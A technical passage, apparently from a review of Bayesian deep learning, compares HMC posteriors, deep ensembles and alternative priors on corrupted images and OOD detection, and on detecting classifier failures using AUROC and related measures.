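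The convolutional network on MNIST revealed a separate problem. EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it brought no significant gain under the brightness and fog corruptions. These corruptions change the average brightness of the image. If a corruption adds a constant $c$ to every pixel, the output of a filter changes, away from the borders, by

$$c\sum_{a,b}w_{a,b},$$

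the constant times the sum of the filter's weights. The brightness corruption raises the inputs by 1.44 standard deviations on average, so a filter whose weights add up to −1 has all its outputs lowered by 1.44. If this makes them all negative, the ReLU turns them into zeros and the feature disappears. A second prior, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but not under Gaussian noise.

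EmpCov can also make results worse. It lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and its log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15 on the version of MNIST with misleading extra pixels. Those pixels vary a lot in training, so EmpCov allows large weights on them. In further tests, a prior that narrowed faster along the low-variance components improved results under Gaussian noise but worsened them under fog. The best prior therefore depends on the shift, which users often don't know in advance.

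### Whether the inference or the prior is at fault

The dead-pixel result holds for a perfectly sampled posterior, so poor sampling can't be the explanation. Under the independent Gaussian prior, a border pixel's brightness is as likely to influence the identity of a digit as a central pixel's. If the real labelling rule were a draw from that prior, predictions should change when a border pixel lights up, as the exact average's do and the MAP network's don't. People know that the border is irrelevant, but the prior doesn't encode this, and training images with black borders can't supply it. The failure therefore comes from violating the second premise of the guarantee, that the prior and likelihood fit the world. The EmpCov experiments support this, because they kept the same sampler and changed only the prior.

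The success of MAP training also depends on the prior. It sets weights that the data don't determine to their most probable value under the prior, which is zero, and zero happens to work well for images. If the prior were centred on 1, it would set these weights to 1 and be sensitive to the same corruptions.

In the earlier examples of misspecification, the posterior became too certain of one wrong model. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues stress that their case is different. The robust MAP solution shows that the model contains a good weight setting, but the posterior remains too wide around it.

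Changing the prior's shape is not enough if the prior still treats every weight alike. Among several alternatives tested on MNIST, Student-t priors, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, matched or exceeded MAP on geometric changes to the digits. A family of priors with adjustable tails matched MAP on one kind of noise but lost accuracy on clean digits. None of the priors in this comparison solved the problems with Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

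Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's (1986) prior does the opposite of EmpCov. Its covariance is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it allows larger weights in directions where the inputs vary little. They expect Zellner's prior to suit data whose informative features have very different scales, and EmpCov to suit images, where directions with little variation are probably uninformative. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the training data can't be used to choose between the two priors, so the choice requires knowledge of the subject, which more computing power for inference can't replace.

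Even if the prior causes the loss of accuracy, it still affects anyone who uses the standard one. Most of the HMC evidence on image classifiers comes from independent Gaussian priors, and a developer who uses these priors and expects noisy inputs has good reason to prefer an ensemble.

### Later remedies

Wang and Aitchison also found a way to repair the original HMC samples without any new sampling. Their method, ShiftMatch, changes the activations in the network so that their mean and covariance over a batch of corrupted test images match those of the training images:

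$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\;\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\;\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}},$$

where $\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ contains the test activations minus their mean, the two matrices $\Sigma$ are covariances, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. In a direction with no variation in training, $\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2}$ is zero, so the random weights have nothing to multiply. The operation leaves the training data unchanged, and the posterior with it, which is why the old samples remain valid. It works at every layer, whereas EmpCov acts only on the first.

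At the highest intensity of CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and the deep ensemble's by 12.4. The larger gain for HMC fits the dead-pixel explanation, but even with the problem largely repaired, HMC was only about as accurate as the ensemble. ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption. A hospital that has just installed a new scanner could collect such a batch, but the method can't help with a single unusual scan.

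*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) offers another remedy. Wang and Aitchison say it is based on a Bayesian interpretation of dropout and needs a modified training objective, so it can't use the existing HMC samples.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, also consider an input feature that is constant in training, but they conclude instead that the prediction should become less certain when the feature takes a new value at test time, because the feature's true effect is unknown. Their method, VIDS, makes the prior depend on the test input as well as the training inputs. They argue that a new input does not affect the uncertainty of a conventional Bayesian neural network because it does not alter the posterior. The posterior does stay the same, but the linear regression result shows that the prediction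 can still become less certain as an input moves away from the training data.

VIDS was more accurate on three CIFAR-10-C corruptions than three methods that base their uncertainty on distance from the training data. A tenth of the 5,000 training images already had the corruption being tested, so the network had some evidence about the directions that mattered. VIDS simulates further shifts by resampling the training data, and resampling can't make a pixel vary if it is black in every image. Slavutsky and Blei did not compare VIDS with HMC, deep ensembles or EmpCov, so their results don't show whether it would solve the dead-pixel problem.

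### Lower accuracy and the error signal

Neither of the 2021 studies measured how well HMC's confidence separates right from wrong predictions on corrupted images. Random weights can lower confidence as well as accuracy, so a less accurate network's confidence is not necessarily worse at identifying errors.

The clearest case is a two-class classifier whose logit is linear in its weights. Weights that the training data don't determine add variance to the logit without changing its mean, so the predicted label stays the same and the confidence falls. If a corruption adds the same variance for every image, this is much like dividing all the logits by one number, and the ranking of images by confidence does not change. But if it adds more variance for some images than others, it can change their order, just as the missing variance did for the input between two clusters of data. The MAP order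 is right if the affected pixels are irrelevant to the label, while the exact average is right if they might matter as much as the prior assumes.

The published likelihoods and calibration errors suggest that HMC becomes less confident on corrupted images. With the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C, HMC had a better average log-likelihood and calibration error than MAP, even though it was less accurate on most corruptions, so it must have been less confident in many of its mistakes. Ensembles did much better than HMC on both measures under strong corruption, and HMC did worse than MAP on both for the strongest pixelation and impulse noise. With the larger network of the 2021 reference, HMC had a slightly worse average log-likelihood than MAP at the highest intensity, and the calibration results were mixed. These measures don't show how well HMC's confidence separated its errors from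 its correct predictions.

Under extreme corruption, a model average can have low confidence on every image and still fail to rank its errors. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if a dead pixel becomes bright enough, a sampled network will typically give every image the same class. Different samples choose different classes, so their average is uncertain, and equally so for every image. A threshold chosen on clean images would then send all the corrupted ones to a reviewer, which is useful if the system receives a mixture of both. If every image has the corruption, the confidence score can't rank them, and its AUROC is 0.5.

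Even an excellent ranking could hardly make up for some of the losses in accuracy. On the strongest pixelation, HMC gets 44% of images right and the MAP solution gets 69%. By the formula for AUGRC, where lower is better, HMC would score 0.157 even if it ranked every mistake as riskier than every correct prediction, while MAP would score 0.155 with a random ranking. However, AUGRC averages over all levels of coverage. A user who accepted only the safest 44% of images would have no errors with the perfectly ranked HMC and 31% errors with the randomly ranked MAP.

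Averaged over all the corruptions, the difference in accuracy between HMC and SGLD is smaller. If, purely for illustration, SGLD had an AUROC of 0.80, HMC would need about 0.93 to match its AUGRC. HMC and the single network are both right on about 71% of the corrupted images, so AUROC would be a fair way to compare them. Anyone could compute HMC's AUROC from the published samples.

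## Whether the exact posterior is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs

A house number, unlike a corrupted photograph, belongs to none of the classes of a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, so the guarantee for the exact average does not cover it. The average could still help catch such inputs if the posterior were reliably uncertain about them. Many researchers assume it is, because all posterior samples have to fit the training data and so should agree near it, but nothing seems to force them to agree far away.

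D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the assumption that the exact posterior is uncertain on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which they define as inputs that are improbable or impossible under the distribution of training inputs.

### Two hypotheses

In one thought experiment, a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates the data over a limited range of inputs. With enough data, the posterior settles on $g$, and the uncertainty disappears outside that range as well as inside it. For example, suppose $g$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 at every input and $h$ gives it 0.1. After 20 training examples, 18 of them from class 1, the odds in favour of $g$ are $9^{16}$, or about two million billion to one, so the posterior is as confident about an input far outside the training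 range as about one in the middle of it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs the opposite case. Every training input is $x=0$, where the labels are fair coin flips under both hypotheses. At $x=1$, the label is always 0 under one hypothesis and always 1 under the other. Mutual information at $x=1$ stays at $\log 2\approx0.69$, the maximum for two classes, however many training examples arrive. A single labelled example at $x=1$ would reduce it to zero. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training examples came from $x=1$ with somewhat noisy labels, the uncertainty would barely fall until the training set had around $1/\eta$ examples.

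Exact inference can therefore remove all the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs or none of it, depending on whether the functions that fit the training data differ on those inputs and how much prior probability those functions have. The prior may give most of its probability to functions that behave alike far from the data. Posterior samples may then agree there, even though people expect them to disagree because a neural network can represent many different functions.

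### Exact inference in an infinitely wide network

D'Angelo and Henning study the exact posterior without sampling by using a result that Neal published in 1996 and others extended to deeper networks in 2018. If the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the layer's width, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The network's architecture and weight prior determine the kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs.

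For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ has the closed form

$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,k_*,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and $k_*$ those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The training labels do not appear in the formula. Once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs are.

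A common choice in Gaussian process regression is the RBF kernel (for radial basis function),

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

with a length scale $\ell$. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces it only within a few length scales. D'Angelo and Henning compare the reduction to a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on every training point and adding them up. The posterior variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which makes it a sensible OOD score.

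For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and $d$ inputs, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

$$k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^\top x'}{d},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{k_0(x,x')}{\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the prior variances of the weights and biases. This kernel depends on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them, and not on the distance between them. The prior variance isn't constant either, because it grows with the length of the input vector.

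A small calculation shows the consequences. Take one training point at (2, 2) and another at (−2, −2), with $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=\ell=1$ and $s^2=0.02$:

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| (2, −2) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

With the RBF kernel, the variance is almost back to its prior value two length scales away from the data. With the ReLU kernel, the midpoint between the training points is further from the data than (3.5, 3.5) but has a lower variance, so the variance of the exact ReLU posterior doesn't reliably increase with distance from the data. The midpoint is still far more uncertain than the training points themselves, which fits Foong and colleagues' finding that exact inference keeps the uncertainty between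 clusters that mean-field inference loses.

### The two-cluster experiment

D'Angelo and Henning ran a fuller version of this comparison. They drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and plotted the posterior standard deviation across the plane. They treated the task as regression because classification has no closed-form posterior, even for a Gaussian process. The region of low uncertainty followed the two clusters with an RBF kernel but not with the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, although that network fitted the training data well.

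They then sampled finite networks with HMC, using five chains of 5,000 steps with 50 leapfrog steps each. At moderate widths the plots already resembled those for infinite width. This suggests that the closed-form results also apply to ordinary networks. However, the evidence is limited to plots of two-dimensional problems, without a numerical measure of agreement. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in an earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that their experiments are limited to low-dimensional problems.

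Another dataset consisted of two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or between the rings. ReLU networks did not have high uncertainty in those empty regions, but a network with radial basis functions (RBFs) as hidden units did. Cosine units also have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and they gave nearly the same map of uncertainty on the two clusters. In these small problems, changing the activation function therefore changed the posterior's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs while inference stayed exact or nearly so.

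Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the weight prior. In a one-dimensional regression sampled with HMC, D'Angelo and Henning compared a prior variance that shrinks as the layer gets wider with one that does not. Both posteriors fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from it was vastly different. Users can apply several methods to find a weight prior that imitates a desired Gaussian process, but they have to specify the region of inputs where the imitation should hold, which is hard to do without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

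ReLU classifiers have a further problem far from the data. Along any straight line out from the origin, a ReLU network's logit eventually becomes linear in the distance. Suppose that in a two-class problem its slope is distributed as $\mathcal N(2,1)$ across posterior samples. Far enough out, 97.7% of the samples give one class a probability near 1 and the other 2.3% give it a probability near 0, so the average levels off at 0.977 rather than returning to 0.5. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for approximate methods on two-dimensional data. Every fully connected ReLU network in the study gave extreme probabilities on OOD inputs, while a Gaussian process classifier stayed around 0.5.

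### Digits instead of dots

D'Angelo and Henning's case against the ReLU kernel is much weaker for images than for two-dimensional inputs. They trained exact Gaussian processes on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per pair, and used the posterior standard deviation to detect either the other eight digits or clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
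|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel matches the RBF kernel on unfamiliar digits and does slightly better on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that the RBF kernel loses its advantage because 1,000 images are too few to cover a 784-pixel input space. A short length scale therefore makes many ordinary test digits look unfamiliar. With a long length scale, some clothing images get low uncertainty because they are closer to a training digit in pixel distance than some test digits are.

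The ReLU kernel may succeed on clothing because its variance grows with the length of the input vector, and images of clothing have more bright pixels than images of handwritten digits. If so, the kernel detects brightness and would miss unfamiliar images that are mostly dark. Consistent with this, D'Angelo and Henning found that the least uncertain points in some two-dimensional slices of image space hardly looked like digits. A high AUROC on one OOD dataset is therefore limited evidence of performance on others.

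### A trade-off with generalisation

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that generalises well may be bad for OOD detection. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires a prior over many different functions, so that the functions that fit the data still disagree elsewhere. But good generalisation often comes from ruling out functions in advance. Similarly, PAC-Bayes upper bounds on prediction error are lower when the posterior fits the data and stays close to the prior, which is easier if the prior already concentrates on suitable functions.

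Their example is a sine wave with noisy observations over about two periods. They compare an RBF kernel with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029, and a higher marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between models. But while the RBF kernel became uncertain as soon as the data ended, the periodic kernel remained confident far outside the training range, so its uncertainty could not be used to identify unfamiliar inputs.

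This conflict is less serious for failure detection than it appears. If the function is periodic, the confident predictions outside the training range are correct, and a reviewer would gain nothing from checking them, though a model with an RBF kernel would flag them all. The periodic prior causes problems only if the pattern doesn't continue outside the training range. In that case the prior is false, which violates the second premise of the guarantee.

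### HMC and ensembles on photographs

Results on photographs are more favourable to exact inference. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 reference posterior on images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, scoring each image by its highest averaged class probability. They compared the posterior with their ensemble of 50 networks and with two specialised methods, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to each class in the network's internal features and measures how far a new image is from the nearest Gaussian.

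| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both datasets, but its lead of 0.004 on CIFAR-100 is barely larger than the standard error, which is about 0.003 for an AUROC near 0.86 with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images. The lead of 0.028 on SVHN is more substantial, but some of it may come from HMC's higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, since familiar images that are hard for a network to classify also get low confidence, which makes them hard to tell from unfamiliar ones.

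The Mahalanobis method, which needs no posterior, beat HMC by 0.11 on SVHN. It measures distance from the training data directly, whereas the RBF kernel does so through the posterior variance. In this comparison, using a suitable measure of distance helped far more than replacing an ensemble with HMC.

Distance in feature space is not a general solution either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then used Mahalanobis distance in its feature space to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

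Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, compared how much the samples from a long HMC run disagreed with how much the members of a ten-network ensemble did. They trained on 1,200 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7. The unfamiliar inputs were the digits 8 and 9, white noise, and digits with added noise. On these inputs, average mutual information, which measures disagreement, was 0.713 for HMC and 0.122 for the ensemble, so the ensemble greatly understated the disagreement between posterior samples. On familiar digits that each method classified correctly, the averages were 0.097 and 0.010, so mutual information was about seven times as high on unfamiliar inputs for HMC and twelve times as high for the ensemble. Averages don't show how much the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so HMC's larger values are not evidence that it ranks the inputs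 better.

### Different priors, small training sets

If the prior determines whether the exact posterior is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, changing the prior should change OOD detection even when the sampling method stays the same. Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, tested this with small ReLU networks and four priors: uniform, Gaussian, Laplace and truncated Cauchy. They sampled the weights with 100 million steps of Metropolis–Hastings, an MCMC method that, like HMC, converges to the exact posterior as the run gets longer. The data were wines, influenza genes, synthetic features and MNIST digits, with some classes left out of training. They counted a false positive whenever the network assigned an input from a left-out class to a known class with a probability above 0.95.

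The choice of prior changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two on some datasets and by orders of magnitude on the influenza genes. No prior was best on all four datasets, and the priors that did best on familiar classes were not consistently the best on missing ones, so a developer can't choose a prior for OOD detection by checking its results on ordinary test data. The Bayesian networks had about a third as many false positives as Monte Carlo dropout on the synthetic data and about a sixth as many on MNIST. But these rates depend on a fixed threshold, so a network can also lower its rate by being less confident about everything.

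*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian networks detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better than conventional ones when trained on 5,000 images or fewer. The table compares the entropy of a conventional network's prediction with two scores from a Bayesian one. Each AUROC is an average over four OOD datasets.

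| Training data | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, Bayesian | Entropy, conventional | Entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 images | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 86.1% | 88.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

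With 500 images, the conventional network was more confident about letters from foreign alphabets than about digits, which gave it an AUROC of 0.15 on that dataset. Its low accuracy suggests that it was a weak baseline. With 5,000 MNIST images, however, the two networks were almost equally accurate, and the Bayesian one was still much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But with 500 images, a distance score computed from the conventional network's logits detected the foreign letters better than the Bayesian version of the same score, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.88.

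Raina and Schmah used mean-field variational inference, so their experiments do not test exact inference. On MNIST they also multiplied the KL term by 0.1, which amounts to cooling the likelihood to $T=0.1$. On CIFAR-10 they centred the prior on weights from a network trained on ImageNet. The conventional network also started from ImageNet weights, and the Bayesian advantage in entropy nearly disappeared on this dataset. The study is good evidence that averaging over weights can help when data are scarce, but it did not compare against an ensemble, and a closer approximation to the posterior might have done better or worse.

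### More data and less disagreement

Li and colleagues, who include Wilson from the HMC study, object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows and its samples agree more, but unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. To demonstrate this, they trained only the last layer of an image network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for its weights. With more training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching the MAP solution's performance.

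Their argument applies when the training data determine all the weights, as they can for a single layer on top of fixed features. It does not apply to Young's construction, where the uncertainty at $x=1$ never falls, or to the weights attached to dead pixels, whose posterior stays as wide as the prior no matter how much data arrive. A full network probably has some weights of each kind. More data would then remove its disagreement on some unfamiliar inputs and leave it unchanged on others.

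They also point out that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers correctly give these photographs high label uncertainty, and scores based on that uncertainty separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In failure detection, an ambiguous photograph is often worth reviewing, so tests that mix misclassified and OOD inputs are fairer than OOD benchmarks to scores that flag such photographs.

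### What better sampling can change

Better sampling can restore uncertainty that an approximation loses, as mean-field inference does between clusters, but it can't add uncertainty that the exact posterior lacks. The Gaussian process calculations have no sampling error, and with the ReLU kernel some empty regions still have less uncertainty than other empty regions closer to the data. Changing that requires a different prior over functions, which in practice means a different architecture or weight prior.

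An ensemble can also get its disagreement from something other than the posterior. Consider a linear model trained without weight decay until it fits the data exactly, with starting weights of variance $\alpha^2$. As with dead pixels, weights in directions where the training inputs are always zero keep their starting values. Young shows that the variance between ensemble members at a new input is then

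$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_*\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_*$ is the part of $x_*$ that lies in those directions. The exact posterior has the same formula with the prior variance in place of $\alpha^2$, apart from the uncertainty left in the directions that the data do determine. If a developer doubles the standard deviation of the starting weights, the ensemble's variance quadruples, although neither the data nor the prior has changed.

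Such a change of scale doesn't affect AUROC, so in this linear case an ensemble could rank unfamiliar inputs almost exactly as the posterior does even if its uncertainty values are too high or too low. A similar difference in scale may explain why HMC and the ensemble had nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-100. It would still change which inputs exceed a fixed review threshold.

Papers that introduce a new approximation to the posterior often report its OOD detection as a sign of quality, which assumes that the exact posterior would do well on the same task. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that unless someone has checked this assumption for the architecture and prior in question, the score doesn't show how close the approximation is to the exact posterior.

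## Direct tests of error detection

Few studies test whether HMC, or another sampler that converges to the exact posterior, detects a classifier's mistakes better than methods that need less compute, and most of the networks they use are small. A difference between two methods may come from how closely each samples the posterior, but it may also come from the number of networks averaged, the prior or the error score.

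### Disagreement on right and wrong predictions

In the experiment on the digits 0 to 7, Liang and colleagues found that HMC samples disagreed far more than ensemble members on unfamiliar images. They also compared the familiar digits that each method classified correctly with those it got wrong. The network had one convolutional layer and 6,320 weights. Besides the long HMC run, they tried short runs of 160 epochs, about as much computation as training one network.

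Some of the short runs sampled a different distribution. It replaces the usual prior, which has variance $v$ and is centred on zero, with a narrower one centred on the trained network:

$$p_s(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\;\mathcal N(w;\,w_{\text{MAP}},\,s\,v\,I).$$

With $v=0.1$ and $s=0.1$, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 around its trained value, instead of 0.32 around zero. The training data influence the sampled distribution twice, through the likelihood and through $w_{\text{MAP}}$, so even an exact sample from it is not a sample from the posterior. This version appears in the table as anchored HMC.

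| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Mutual information, right | Mutual information, wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 176 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Ensemble of 80 | 178 | 92.5% | 0.011 | 0.060 | 5.5 |
| Short HMC, full posterior | 160 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 1.1 |
| Anchored HMC, 10 chains | 160 | 93.0% | 0.056 | 0.265 | 4.7 |
| Anchored HMC, 80 chains | 160 | 93.1% | 0.070 | 0.299 | 4.3 |
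| Long HMC, full posterior | 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.41 | 4.2 |

The short run on the full posterior was meant to sample from the right distribution but stopped far from it. Its samples disagreed almost as much on correct predictions as on wrong ones, so their disagreement was nearly useless for finding errors. Liang and colleagues consider the uncertainty from such short runs valuable, but their main evidence is that the samples disagree strongly on unfamiliar inputs.

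Long HMC had the highest disagreement on wrong predictions, but the ensemble had the larger ratio of disagreement on wrong predictions to disagreement on right ones. Neither comparison establishes which method ranks errors better. Adding 0.1 to all the ensemble's disagreement values would reduce its ratio from 5.5 to 1.4 without changing the ranking of the images, so its AUROC would stay the same.

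Averages for separate groups of images show more about how the two methods rank images. Liang and colleagues report them for each of the eight familiar digits, the two digits left out of training, digits with added noise, and white noise. On the familiar digits, HMC's average mutual information is 6 to 13 times the ensemble's. But both methods put the twelve groups in the same order, except that the digits 4 and 6 swap places, and the ensemble's averages for those two are practically equal. With total entropy as the score, the order of the eight familiar digits differs only in two neighbouring pairs. The ensemble therefore greatly understates disagreement but agrees with HMC about which kinds of image are uncertain. The two methods could still rank images within a group differently.

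The difference in scale between the ensemble and long HMC is also much smaller for total entropy, which is closer to the error score that the theory recommends. On wrong predictions, total entropy averages 0.79 for the ensemble and 0.97 for long HMC, a factor of 1.2, compared with a factor of 7.5 for mutual information.

Even the long run had not converged. Liang and colleagues give its length as 200,000 epochs in their text but 20,000 in their table, and their separate results for several run lengths match the table. In those results, accuracy rises from 93.6% at 20,000 epochs to 94.8% at 200,000 and 95.1% at 1.8 million, so the longest run made 24% fewer errors than the run used in the comparison. The ratio of average mutual information on wrong predictions to that on right ones hardly changed. In one of the longer runs, the averages were 0.49 and 0.12, a ratio of 4.1.

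### A detector trained on labelled failures

Liang and colleagues also measured detection by AUROC, but for the anchored samplers rather than long HMC. For each image, they computed six quantities instead of a single uncertainty score. These were total entropy, mutual information, the average top probability, the average margin between the two highest probabilities, and the variances of the top probability and the margin across networks. They then trained a second neural network, with 50 hidden units, to predict failures from these six numbers. Mutual information and the two variances, which measure disagreement between networks, are always zero for the MAP solution.

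The comparison also included sequential Monte Carlo. This method starts with a group of weight settings drawn from the prior and increases the influence of the likelihood in stages. At each stage it copies the settings that fit the data well, drops those that fit badly, and moves the remaining settings with a few MCMC steps. Each group also produces an estimate of $p(D)$, which serves as its weight when several groups are combined, whereas combined HMC chains normally have equal weights.

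| Method | Networks averaged | AUROC ± standard error | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | 0.828 ± 0.013 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 0.855 ± 0.003 | 0.807 |
| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 0.824 ± 0.017 | 0.783 |
| Anchored sequential Monte Carlo | 80 | 0.884 ± 0.006 | 0.826 |
| Anchored HMC | 10 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.820 |
| Anchored HMC | 80 | 0.892 ± 0.001 | 0.825 |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are failures) with recall (the share of failures that the detector flags). The standard errors come from five runs. With ten networks each, HMC beat the ensemble by 0.030, far more than the variation between runs. Neither the number of networks nor the amount of computation explains this difference.

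More exact inference does not explain the result well either, because the sampler stayed near one trained solution and ran for only 160 steps. All its chains had the same anchor, whereas the ensemble members came from separate training runs. The result goes against Wilson and Izmailov's argument that samples from different basins matter most, at least for a network this small. This may be because the ensemble's members were too similar. Enlarging the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks barely increased their disagreement.

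For sequential Monte Carlo, the number of networks mattered more than the choice between an ensemble and HMC. Its AUROC rose by 0.060 when eight groups of ten networks replaced a single group. A single group probably contains few substantially different parameter settings because its networks are repeatedly copied. The extra weighting by $p(D)$ gave sequential Monte Carlo no advantage over the equally weighted HMC chains.

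The result also depends on how the test defines a failure. The test set had 2,000 familiar digits and 2,000 other images, split equally among eights, nines, noisy digits and white noise. All of the other images counted as failures, including noisy digits that the network classified correctly. The second network had trained on images of the same four kinds, so the test did not measure how it would handle a new kind of unfamiliar input.

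At an accuracy of about 92.5%, the networks misclassified roughly 150 familiar digits, so only 7% of the failures were ordinary mistakes. Since AUROC averages over failures, the reported figure is approximately

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx0.07\,A_{\text{mistakes}}+0.93\,A_{\text{unfamiliar}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC for one kind of failure against the correctly classified digits. To produce the gap of 0.037 between the ensemble and 80-chain HMC through ordinary mistakes alone, $A_{\text{mistakes}}$ would have to differ by more than 0.5. Most of the gap must therefore come from unfamiliar images. HMC could even have been worse than the ensemble at finding ordinary mistakes.

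The reported precision and recall also allow a rough estimate of selective risk. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the ensemble accepts about 34% of the images, and about 16% of those are failures. The 80 HMC chains accept 35%, and about 13% of those are failures. Both detectors reject more than a third of the familiar digits that the network classified correctly. This would create a lot of unnecessary work for reviewers if unfamiliar images were rare instead of making up half of the inputs.

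The difference looked much larger at the default threshold of 0.5, where the ensemble's detector found 21% of the failures and the 80 chains' detector found 47%. Their F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.62. Choosing a better threshold for each method reduced this gap from 0.28 to 0.02. Most of the chains' apparent advantage therefore came from where the detectors' scores lay relative to the default threshold. A developer with some labelled failures can correct this by adjusting the threshold, without better inference.

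### Film reviews and photographs

In the same detection test on IMDB film reviews, a frozen language model (a sentence encoder) turned each review into 768 numbers. Only the final layer, with 1,538 weights, was Bayesian. The failures to detect were misclassified film reviews and 25,000 unrelated texts, such as reviews and listings of household appliances.

With a single trainable layer and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has only one peak. All members of an ensemble therefore train towards the same solution, and they differ mainly because training stops before they reach it. Liang and colleagues found that whether the ensemble or the sampler did better depended on the prior variance, although this case should favour a sampler that measures the width of the peak.

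| Prior variance | Method, 10 networks | Accuracy | AUROC ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | Ensemble | 84.8% | 0.896 ± 0.025 |
| 1/40 | Anchored HMC | 86.7% | 0.905 ± 0.001 |
| 1 | Ensemble | 87.8% | 0.959 ± 0.003 |
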